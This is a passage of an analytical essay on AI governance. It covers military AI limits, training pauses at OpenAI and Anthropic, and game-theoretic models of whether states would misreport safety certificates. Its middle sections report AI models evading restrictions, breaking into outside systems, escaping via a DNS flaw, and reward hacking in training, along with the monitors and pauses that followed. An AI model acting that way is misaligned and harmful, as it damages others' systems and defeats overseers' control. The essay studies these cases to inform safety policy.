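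These restrictions were not mainly about loss of control. A model that helps an agency monitor Americans is doing what its operators want. The limit on autonomous weapons is more closely related to loss of control, since it would keep a person between the model and a strike. But it would apply equally to a weapon that always followed its operators' instructions.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, so by that account the restriction on weapons would not have stopped anything the military was doing. It would have removed an option that, according to the new doctrine, the military may need, and it would have let a supplier decide when the military could use that option. Unlike the nuclear promise, which covered both countries, a clause in an American company's contract also does not restrain China's armed forces.

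A certificate between governments could avoid two of these objections, because each government would accept the limit for itself and so would its rival. The lost option would remain a problem, since a state might refuse to rule out autonomy it doesn't use today if it expects to need it in a war.

### Why the speed of combat matters

Little capability is lost when limits reserve a few slow decisions for people or withhold access that the task doesn't require. Much more is lost when a person has to approve every action of a system that acts quickly or has many units, or when human control depends on a link that an enemy can cut. A late review at the software company delayed a feature, but in combat the enemy's attack limits the time for approval, and approving a response is useless after the missile has hit.

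If both air forces require approval for every order, the first to drop the rule could reroute its drones 61 times as fast, and changing the permissions might take only minutes. Each side therefore has reason to fear that the other will do so first. The nuclear promise creates less of this fear, because a state gains little by letting a machine make the decision a few minutes sooner.

Two rivals might therefore agree on approval rules that apply only in peacetime. A patrol over the air force's own territory can usually wait two minutes for an officer's approval, and a runaway drone does some of its worst damage in peacetime, when it could start a war that neither side wanted. Such an agreement would be hardest to keep in a crisis, when each side expects the other to fire first. A runaway drone would be most dangerous then, but each side would also worry most about a two-minute delay.

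## What deployment gates and training pauses held back

An air force can drop an approval rule in minutes because the rule never changed the model. A deployment gate can go further and stop a model's training as well as its use. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on their models for safety reasons several times in 2026, which provides the best public evidence of what developers give up by using such gates.

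### Gates on use and gates on training

Suppose the air force trains an agent to plan air operations for a whole region, and the agent fails a shutdown test. A gate on use keeps officers from relying on the agent until it passes. The air force's fielded capability stays the same, but its underlying capability has already grown, and engineers can keep training the agent. A gate on training makes the engineers stop too, so the underlying capability stops growing.

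A gate on training gives a rival a longer response window, so it reassures the rival more, but the state also gives up more.

Development and deployment can overlap inside an AI company. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts training and fine-tuning as development, and releasing a system to certain users or applying it to real-world tasks as deployment. But AI companies apply their unreleased models to the task of building the next ones, so keeping a model from the company's own researchers can also slow development. The air force has much less of this problem, because a patrol agent doesn't help design its successor.

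### OpenAI's pauses

The earliest of OpenAI's 2026 pauses restricted the use of a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, dated 20 July 2026, describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods. A limited group of employees used it under monitoring. When the model ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, where earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught this, so the company suspended access. OpenAI doesn't say how long the suspension lasted.

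Development continued in the meantime. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. Part of the training helped the model remember its instructions during long tasks, which also kept it within its limits for longer. OpenAI then restored limited access to a model that was safer and probably more useful.

The next pause extended to training. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that involved running code or using tools with possible internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement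 learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. It used that time to isolate its training environments better and extend its monitoring.

OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and work on customer products continued.

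By then OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August it said Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its set of if-then rules, requires stronger safeguards for such a model both during development and before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready.

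Many of Astra's training and testing jobs then had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. A gate can help safety catch up this way, by delaying capability work longer than safety research.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after the new requirements were in place, but some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. OpenAI now confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release, with the most advanced cybersecurity abilities limited to a group of testers at first. On 9 September OpenAI said it had also begun requiring Astra to go through an alignment evaluation before more employees could use it.

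On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training got limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that the model exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) links this pause to other incidents, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before announcing the pause. OpenAI's later account attributes the pause to the 20 September escape.

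OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the models now train without internet access.

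The last case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so the decision withheld the model from customers without stopping OpenAI from building on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models OpenAI holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

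### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the company's own measures. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks (reward hacking). The company went back to a version from before the problem and changed the training tasks.

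By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments, meaning practice tasks and the systems that score them, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped adding or altering production environments for about a month, a narrower measure than stopping training. It found problems in more than 10% of them and reinstated those only after fixing them. In the same period it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

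On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after an outside evaluator mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August. Testing a model doesn't make it more capable, so the pause mostly held back Anthropic's own risk evaluation. Pausing tests can still delay a release if the model has to pass them first.

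Anthropic also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments used to train unreleased models for several weeks. It used the time to build a monitor that detects and blocks escape attempts. Most of this training had restarted by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending human review or a better monitor.

Fortune (2026) noted that both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments, where models can learn to cheat for a reward. Developers also rely on these environments to make models better at long tasks. They can remove the bad environments and keep the good ones once they know which are which, but until then they have to trade safety against capability growth in the same training run.

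Anthropic went further after October. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, so this held back underlying capability more directly than the summer's pauses had. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and it moved more than 100 additional technical employees to such work.

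### How large the cost was

None of these pauses is long enough to show up clearly in measures of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If all progress had stopped for two weeks, the best score would be about half a point lower. Epoch's tables have differed by nearly as much, 0.4 points, on the score of a single older model. Even a six-week halt would lower the best score by only about 1.6 points. That score also changes only when a better model appears, so an outsider couldn't tell a pause from an ordinary gap between releases.

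The companies themselves are the only source on what they lost to the pauses. A company has reason to describe its losses as large if it wants credit for caution, or as small if it wants to reassure investors. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for either. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, not including the training it put off.

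OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring, which continued after training resumed, uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to generate their output. With a fixed amount of computing power, monitored work would therefore fall by about a sixth. The two training pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, covered about 7% of a year and affected only part of OpenAI's work. The monitoring could easily hold back more work than the pauses did, though OpenAI can offset it by buying more chips. More chips wouldn't recover the weeks lost to the pauses.

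It is also unclear how much the pauses improved safety. In simulated tests based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. But OpenAI credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment research, so the delay may have contributed little to it. The escape on 20 September showed that the summer's security work had left gaps. When OpenAI's agents then tested the defences, they found ways to escape and reach the live internet.

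OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but in October they said they had not verified this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety.

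Still, the pauses are fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the view that safety can be separated from capability restraint. Two companies with strong reasons to keep training decided they couldn't do it safely at full speed. The pauses also support the view that the need for restraint depends on circumstances, since most of the work restarted within weeks, once the companies were satisfied that they had repaired the environments. Some smaller burdens are permanent, such as monitoring and the lack of internet access during training. A state that certified these practices might have to accept similar burdens even in a year without pauses.

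### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made its 2026 pauses after it had narrowed its commitment to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was one of the earliest if-then frameworks. In it, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

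Anthropic's main reason for the revision was that a careful developer that stops alone leaves less careful ones to set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Supporters inside the company also thought that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety research and regular reports on risk.

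Critics had understood the old policy as a promise to stop even if nobody else did. They objected that the new condition removes the promise when it matters most, because a developer with a rival close behind is under the greatest pressure to skimp on safety. They could add that if Anthropic can revise a commitment once it becomes hard to keep, other developers have little reason to rely on the next one.

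Anthropic's reasoning fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader gains little safety by slowing down if its rival soon catches up. But the critics are right that Anthropic's public promise to stop was useful even if Anthropic never had to keep it. In the model's middle region, firms slow down only if they expect each other to, and withdrawing the promise makes that expectation less reasonable.

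Anthropic's later pauses show that a developer may hold back without a pledge, at least for a short time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading American companies. He put the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, but it could be half of one American company's lead over another. Anthropic was giving up part of its lead in the way Carlsmith describes, and a company without a lead might not have paused.

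Competition also affects what companies tell each other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), published the day after OpenAI announced its summer pause, reports Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic's pause seems to have been narrower than OpenAI's. But a competitor relying on the first statement would have concluded that Anthropic was training without interruption.

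OpenAI said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI wants common standards so that a more careful company doesn't fall behind.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI had already proposed a standard of this kind in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during its second pause. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

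Safety cases usually support a decision about use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to deployment in a given context. A regional planner could have a good safety case for exercises and none for combat, and the air force would then use it only in exercises. But if the engineers need a safety case before training the planner further and can't make one, the planner stops improving.

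Suppose a training run takes 12 weeks, and the developer needs a new safety case after every three weeks of training to continue. If training has to wait a week for each of the three cases, the run takes 15 weeks. If the cases get harder as the model improves and take one, three and nine weeks, the run takes 25 weeks. If nobody can make the third case, the run ends with a quarter of the training undone. Developers could prepare each case while training was still under way, so easy cases might cause no delay. The rule restrains capability only when training would otherwise get ahead of the safety work, and it then stops training until the safety case is ready.

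OpenAI's proposal sets no explicit limit on capability, but a developer that followed it strictly could improve its models only as fast as it could show they were safe, which would be pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's sense.

The proposal leaves some gaps. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A developer could also avoid some of the proposal's limits by putting more effort into pretraining. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would close some of these gaps by requiring a risk assessment before a company starts training a new frontier model or uses it internally, and by letting regulators block either step.

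OpenAI has put part of its own idea into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that lets OpenAI stop a research job within 35 seconds of deciding to. Every research job that uses AI agents must now have an approved safety case. This is a real change from May, when OpenAI applied the risk processes in its governance framework to models it had already deployed, mostly outside the company. But OpenAI still judges its own safety cases, and a weak approval process could turn the requirement into paperwork that never stops a run.

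At the end of November, according to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They also want an adjustable limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. These proposals are close to the view that safety is restraint, although OpenAI had written in September that safety "does not stand in the way of progress".

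Such a rule would be awkward for two states that will certify safety but won't declare capability. To decide which threshold applies, an inspectorate would have to know how capable the model is, and the certificate would reveal at least that the model had not passed the next threshold.

### From companies to armed forces

Armed forces publish little about how they train AI, so AI companies are the best available substitute. They are a good one in some ways, because they compete with rivals a few months behind, don't want to lose control of their own systems, and are reluctant to stop developing them. If a company will hold back a valuable model after a serious failure, an air force might too.

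The American military has paused the use of ordinary equipment over safety. It grounded its V-22 Osprey aircraft for about three months after a crash off Japan killed eight people in November 2023. But it was not fighting a major war, and it had other aircraft for much of the work. The grounding also restricted only the use of the aircraft, so it is not evidence of whether a military would stop developing a better weapon.

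The companies also faced pressures that an air force may not. Their agents reached other organisations' systems, which made the incidents hard to hide, and OpenAI now faces a lawsuit. An agent that escapes its limits on a closed military network may affect nobody outside the armed forces, so officers could repair it quietly or decide that the exercise was too important to interrupt. Political leaders may also discourage pauses. Condon reports that when OpenAI paused in September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

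Armed forces depend on AI companies for many of their most capable general-purpose models. A law requiring safety cases before frontier training could continue would therefore hold back part of a military's underlying capability, even if the military itself had accepted no rule. A government could avoid this by exempting models for defence, and a rival would want to know whether it had.

Without a rule on training, a military could sincerely promise to limit its use of AI and still grow much stronger. For example, an air force that kept its regional planning system out of service for three months could spend those months training a far better one.

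## Whether certifying safety gives states a reason to misreport

An air force that certifies its old planning system is out of service is telling the truth if nobody uses that system, even while it trains a better one. It would be misreporting if officers were still planning raids with the old system, or if it certified that engineers had tested an agent for three months when they had stopped after one. A state might misreport simply to look more responsible than it is. A more worrying motive is to gain an advantage over a rival that believes the certificate and honours its own. The same motive makes limits on weapons hard to agree on, and safety certificates were supposed to avoid it.

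### From false restraint to false safety

The argument that certificates don't avoid it goes as follows:

1. A state gains when its rival holds back and loses when it holds back itself. Advocates of racing to AGI usually assume this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the order of outcomes that this assumption implies: racing alone is best, then both holding back, then both racing, and holding back alone is worst.
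2. Each state knows more about its own AI than its rival does. Inspections could narrow the gap, but states resist them, partly because of what Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) call a trade-off between proving compliance and exposing weaknesses.
3. A state can therefore gain by declaring restraint falsely. The general idea comes from James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which argues that states have incentives to misrepresent what only they know.
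4. Some safety practices also cost a state relative capability. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built such a cost into *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of an AI race in which taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win.
5. A certificate for such a practice then has the same payoffs as a restraint declaration, so a state can gain by certifying falsely.

Fearon wanted to explain why states fight wars when some settlement would leave both sides better off. In his account, states often exaggerate their strength to get better terms, but sometimes hide it, for example to keep an opponent from preparing. A state that falsely declares restraint is hiding its strength. Fearon did not apply his argument to AI safety, and whether it applies depends on how much a state gives up by following the safety practice.

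In a model by Armstrong and his co-authors, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster follows. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the teams are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calls the result a race to the bottom on safety.

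Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.3 in capability, and each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. If both promise full safety, the leader wins without any risk. But the trailing team could win instead by secretly cutting its safety from 1 to just under 0.7. It would accept the resulting 30% chance of disaster because it would lose if it kept its promise. If the leader expects this, it can only be sure of winning by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which makes disaster 70% likely. The trailing team has the stronger reason to cheat, since the leader wins anyway if both keep their promises.

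Few rivals are that hostile, and few safety practices reduce capability as much as they do in this model. A safety practice also protects the state that follows it, so a state has reason to cheat only if the advantage it gives up by complying is worth more to it than that protection.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Two rival states can each follow a safety practice, such as testing every new agent for several months. Each state that does so cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Each state values avoiding the catastrophe at 100 units, so one state's practice is worth 2 units to each of them. But a state that follows the practice also loses c units of advantage to its rival.

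The table shows one state's payoff for a cheap practice, a costly practice, and a cheap practice that the state believes cuts the risk by only 0.1 points.

| | c = 0.5, risk cut of 2 points | c = 5, risk cut of 2 points | c = 0.5, risk cut of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Only the rival complies | 2.5 | 7 | 0.6 |
| Only this state complies | 1.5 | -3 | -0.4 |
| Neither complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

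At a cost of 0.5, a state does best by complying, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 2.5 if the rival complies, and 1.5 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. A state that complies has no violation to hide, so its certificate should be true.

At a cost of 5, a state gets 4 if both states comply and 7 if it cheats while its rival complies, so it gains 3 more from a false certificate than from a true one. The complying rival gets -3. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns about this outcome, in which a careful state weakens its own AI industry and still faces the hazards created by a careless one. The payoffs are in the same order as those of the racing advocates, even though the practice is a safety measure and nobody has declared a limit on capability.

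In this example, a state privately gains 2 units from the practice, so its temptation to cheat is the practice's cost, c, minus 2. A practice that costs less than 2 units creates no temptation.

The private gain also depends on what the state believes. If a government thinks the practice cuts the risk by only 0.1 points, it expects a private gain of only 0.1 units. It would then expect to gain 0.4 units by cheating, even if the practice required giving up only 0.5 units. Two governments could therefore sign the same certificate for this practice, and only the more sceptical one would have a reason to cheat. The sceptical government might be right that the practice does little.

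A state can also skip a practice without lying about it. Suppose the sceptical government faces a rival that believes in the 2 points. If the practice takes away 0.5 points, the rival will comply in any case, so the sceptic gains no more from a false certificate than from openly refusing. It has a strategic reason to lie only if the rival would stop complying once it learned the truth. That is more likely when the practice takes away more points, since a rival that knew its payoff was -3 would want to stop.

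### Where the temptation comes from

In the example, a state has two reasons to do less than would be best for both states. It counts only its own 2 units of benefit, ignoring the 2 that go to its rival, and it loses ground to the rival by complying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a model of AI companies to estimate how much each of these reasons matters, along with ordinary impatience.

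Three companies in Gan's model choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Moving faster raises a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Gan asks how much another month of delay has to reduce the total danger before a company will accept it. He measures this by cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period of development. A racing company accepts the month only if it cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.083. That figure is the sum of three parts:

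- Discounting contributes 0.0025, because a company prefers to receive its profits sooner.
- Shared hazard contributes 0.005, because each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds.
- The contest contributes 0.075, because a company that delays alone is less likely to win the prize.

If a common rule delayed all three companies together, another month of delay would be worthwhile to them even if it cut the hazard by only 0.0025. No company would lose ground to the others, and together they would take the whole danger into account.

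The contest's large share partly reflects Gan's assumptions. He assumed that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, then made the contest strong enough to produce that choice. He also assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If he lowers that chance to 25%, the required cut falls from 0.083 to 0.017, and the contest explains 44% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 65%. Both percentages are averages over the two orders in which he removes the contest and the shared hazard.

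The distinction matters for certificates because some practices cost money without weakening a state against its rival. Suppose the practice in the worked example costs 3 units of money but doesn't put the state at a disadvantage. If both states comply, each gets 1. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheat gets 2, so each state can still gain 1 by cheating. But the cheated state gets -1 instead of -3, and it could stop paying for the practice. It has less to fear from a false certificate because the cheat has saved money without gaining an advantage.

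Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) are more pessimistic about states in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They assume that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If alignment slows the growth of capability, each state does best to cut alignment as far as it can. Both end up with less alignment than they would jointly choose, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

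This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions Catalini and colleagues make. Their security formula contains no term for losing control, so a state that cares only about security as they define it gets no private gain from alignment. In the worked example, that would make the temptation equal to c, and any positive c would be a reason to cheat. They defend the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment is a prospective one. That may describe how some governments think, but a commander whose drones had stopped obeying would see misalignment as an immediate danger too. The conclusion also depends on alignment slowing capability down, which people who think safety is separable from restraint deny.

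### How long a state can hide

A state with a reason to cheat may still comply, because its rival may find out and respond. Suppose the payoffs at a cost of 5 recur every year, and the rival permanently drops the practice once it discovers the deception. Compared with honest compliance, the cheat gains 3 units a year until discovery and loses 4 a year afterwards. If discovery takes one year, the cheat is worse off overall by the end of the second. But this assumes that the cheat's advantage ends at discovery, and a lead in AI could last much longer.

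In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can gain a lasting lead by racing secretly. A firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment makes it public. If one firm races while its rival advances capability only as fast as safety, the rival can't react until that time has passed. Both firms then race at the same speed, so the cheating firm can keep its lead. If safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's capability, two years of undetected racing give the cheating firm a lead equal to one year of progress at racing speed.

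Hidden capability therefore makes pacing harder to sustain, but how much harder depends on the danger. With the numbers used earlier for their basic model, their formula gives these results:

| Yearly hazard beyond the safety threshold | Longest hidden period at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | None |
| 2.2% | About 10 months |
| 3% | About 4.8 years |
| 5% or more | Any length |

If the hazard is 3%, the firms could tolerate far more secrecy than AI companies seem to manage, but if it is 2.2%, hiding a new model for a year would be enough to undermine pacing. Two governments with these estimates would therefore disagree about whether a year of secrecy mattered, even though their views of the danger are fairly similar.

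The model may understate the danger of hidden capability in armed forces. It assumes that hidden capability always becomes public after a fixed time, because a firm has to deploy an AI system to profit from it. But an air force may prefer to keep its best planning system secret until a war starts, and by then it may be too late for the rival to catch up.

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), argues that restraint benefits both countries in an agreement, but that the agreement holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. As this time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In one example, where the leading country has 12 months to respond, voluntary cooperation lasts a little under 19 months. The paper lists verified safety commitments among the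 things that could extend cooperation, so certificates might help to preserve restraint even if they can't replace it.

More openness about capability is not always safer, though. As Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely. In their model, a leader that learns its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. It can invest more in safety if it learns that the rival is far behind, but on balance information raises the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) also study how incomplete information about capabilities affects investment in safety.

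The two findings are compatible because teams in the older model choose their safety only once. They can use information about a rival to decide how many corners to cut, but not to punish a rival that breaks a promise. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish such a rival, so information helps them cooperate. A certificate showing that two air forces are nearly level might encourage both to cut corners if they expect one decisive contest, but help them hold back if they expect to keep responding to each other for years.

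### If a certificate covers only cheap practices

The simplest reply to the misreporting argument is to leave out of the certificate any practice that would much reduce a state's military advantage. An air force loses almost nothing in battle by keeping tamper-proof logs or fixing a faulty shutdown switch, so it has little reason to lie about doing either. In the worked example, a certificate could cover any practice that reduced a state's advantage by less than 2 units, and both states would honour it.

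However, both states would also follow those practices without a certificate. At a cost of 0.5, a state does better by complying whether or not its rival does, so it needs no agreement. At a cost of 5, an agreement could make both states better off, but each has a reason to cheat. In this example, a state needs a certificate to adopt the practice only if c exceeds the private gain of 2, and in that case it is also tempted to certify falsely.

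Gan's model contains a version of the unnecessary certificate. The model normally fixes how much computing power each company uses for safety. But computing power that serves customers has no value in the model, so a company free to choose would move it to safety. Companies would then already want to do the extra safety work that a rule would require.

Requiring more safety work also wouldn't slow racing companies down. In the model, if every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule also set the speed of research. An honest certificate of safety work could still be worth having if it achieved that 21-point reduction, but most of the danger would remain. Real companies earn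 money by serving customers, so the extra safety work would cost them more than it does in the model, and some might be tempted to fake it.

The history of arms control fits the dilemma fairly well. Lamberth and Scharre conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. States have mostly given up chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also much more useful to them. The American and Chinese promise on nuclear decisions may be a similar case.

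The dilemma is less strict in practice, partly because a state is not a single decision-maker. A government may want thorough testing while a squadron commander wants the new agent sooner. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states have imperfect control over their armed forces. A certificate could help a government enforce a practice that was already in its interest, especially if someone outside the chain of command had to sign it.

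A practice may also be worth more when both states follow it. Suppose testing cuts the risk by 2 points if only one state does it and by 8 if both do, because a single careless air force can start the war both fear. With c still at 5, each state gets 8 if both comply and 7 if it cheats while the other complies, so neither gains by cheating. But complying alone still gives -3, so neither wants to comply unless it expects the other to. This is a stag hunt, and a certificate would be both useful and honest if it convinced each state that the other would comply.

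Certifying safety practices that require little sacrifice could also make it easier to certify more demanding ones later. Lamberth and Scharre observe that new arms control often builds on earlier agreements about related weapons. Ancient prohibitions on poison, for example, helped lead to the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons. Two air forces that had exchanged certificates for shutdown switches would at least have inspectors, shared definitions and some experience of each other's honesty. But a state has nothing to gain by lying about a practice that requires little sacrifice, so its honesty there is weak evidence that it would be honest about a more demanding one.

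### Whether a cheap certificate reassures a rival

Even if a certificate covers only what a state would do anyway, it could reassure a neighbour that can't see how well the state has tested its drones. The neighbour would have less reason to expect a drone to cross the border by accident.

Accidents can end restraint between enemies. Lamberth and Scharre recount how Britain and Germany spared each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940, German bombers flew off target and hit central London. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, Hitler launched the Blitz, and all attempts at restraint ended. Fewer accidents would give two air forces fewer chances to escalate in this way.

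A certificate can also make the remaining accidents look more suspicious. Suppose drones cross a border five times a year, four times by accident and once as a deliberate probe. If better safety practices cut the accidents to one, the neighbouring state sees two crossings a year, but half of them are deliberate instead of a fifth. The neighbour would then be right to take each crossing more seriously.

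A state that falsely certified the practices would still have its four accidents, and the neighbour would treat each as having an even chance of being deliberate, which would make them more likely to start a war. This gives the state a reason not to lie. Limits on missiles create no close equivalent, since a secretly built missile doesn't cross the border by accident and provoke the neighbour. The deterrent is strongest for practices that prevent visible accidents, and does little to stop a state from lying about tests on a system that never leaves the laboratory.

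A safety certificate that was easy to obtain wouldn't show that a rival wasn't racing to build more capable AI. Fearon's explanation of bluffing suggests that a message is convincing only if a state with something to hide would be harmed by sending it. A racing state would lose little by certifying its shutdown switches, because it wants them to work too.

Roussel and colleagues describe "Trust", a stag hunt over superintelligence whose outcome depends on how far each country can signal its intentions. A certificate that helped with this would have to cover something a racing country would be reluctant to do, such as holding back its best model. That reluctance would also give the country a strong motive to fake the certificate.

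### Whether fear of catastrophe is enough

A state might honour a certificate that requires a large sacrifice because it fears catastrophe more than it wants an advantage. In the worked example, the private gain from complying equals the cut in risk multiplied by the value the state places on avoiding catastrophe. If that value is 100 units, a 2-point cut is worth 2. If it were 300 units, the same cut would be worth 6, and the state would comply even if it lost 5 by doing so, whatever its rival did. The temptation not to comply disappears once the value passes 250 units.

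Roussel and colleagues base their case for a superintelligence moratorium on this possibility. They compare the harm from losing control with the benefit of winning the race safely, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm is great enough, both countries pause without needing to trust each other.

A rough version of their calculation estimates how high the cost would have to be. Suppose a country is sure to win if it races alone, has an even chance of winning safely if both pause, and gets nothing from a rival's win. If a safe win is worth 1 unit, racing alone is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the cost of a catastrophe, while pausing together is worth 0.5. The country prefers to pause if a catastrophe would cost more than about 2.3 units. If a rival's safe win is worth 0.3 to it, because the benefits spread, the figure falls to about 1.3.

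Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone would presumably put the cost far above 2.3. But that figure applies only when the rival also pauses, and the two countries may not reach their thresholds together. In what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leading country is frightened enough to pause while the trailing country sees a chance to overtake it. The trailing country would also have the most to gain by falsely certifying that it had paused.

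*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that fear is enough. In its model, states may race even when they expect a net loss from racing, because they expect to lose more if the rival gets there first. A catastrophe caused by the rival would be just as bad for them as one they caused, so fear makes every option look worse and doesn't necessarily favor restraint. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged.

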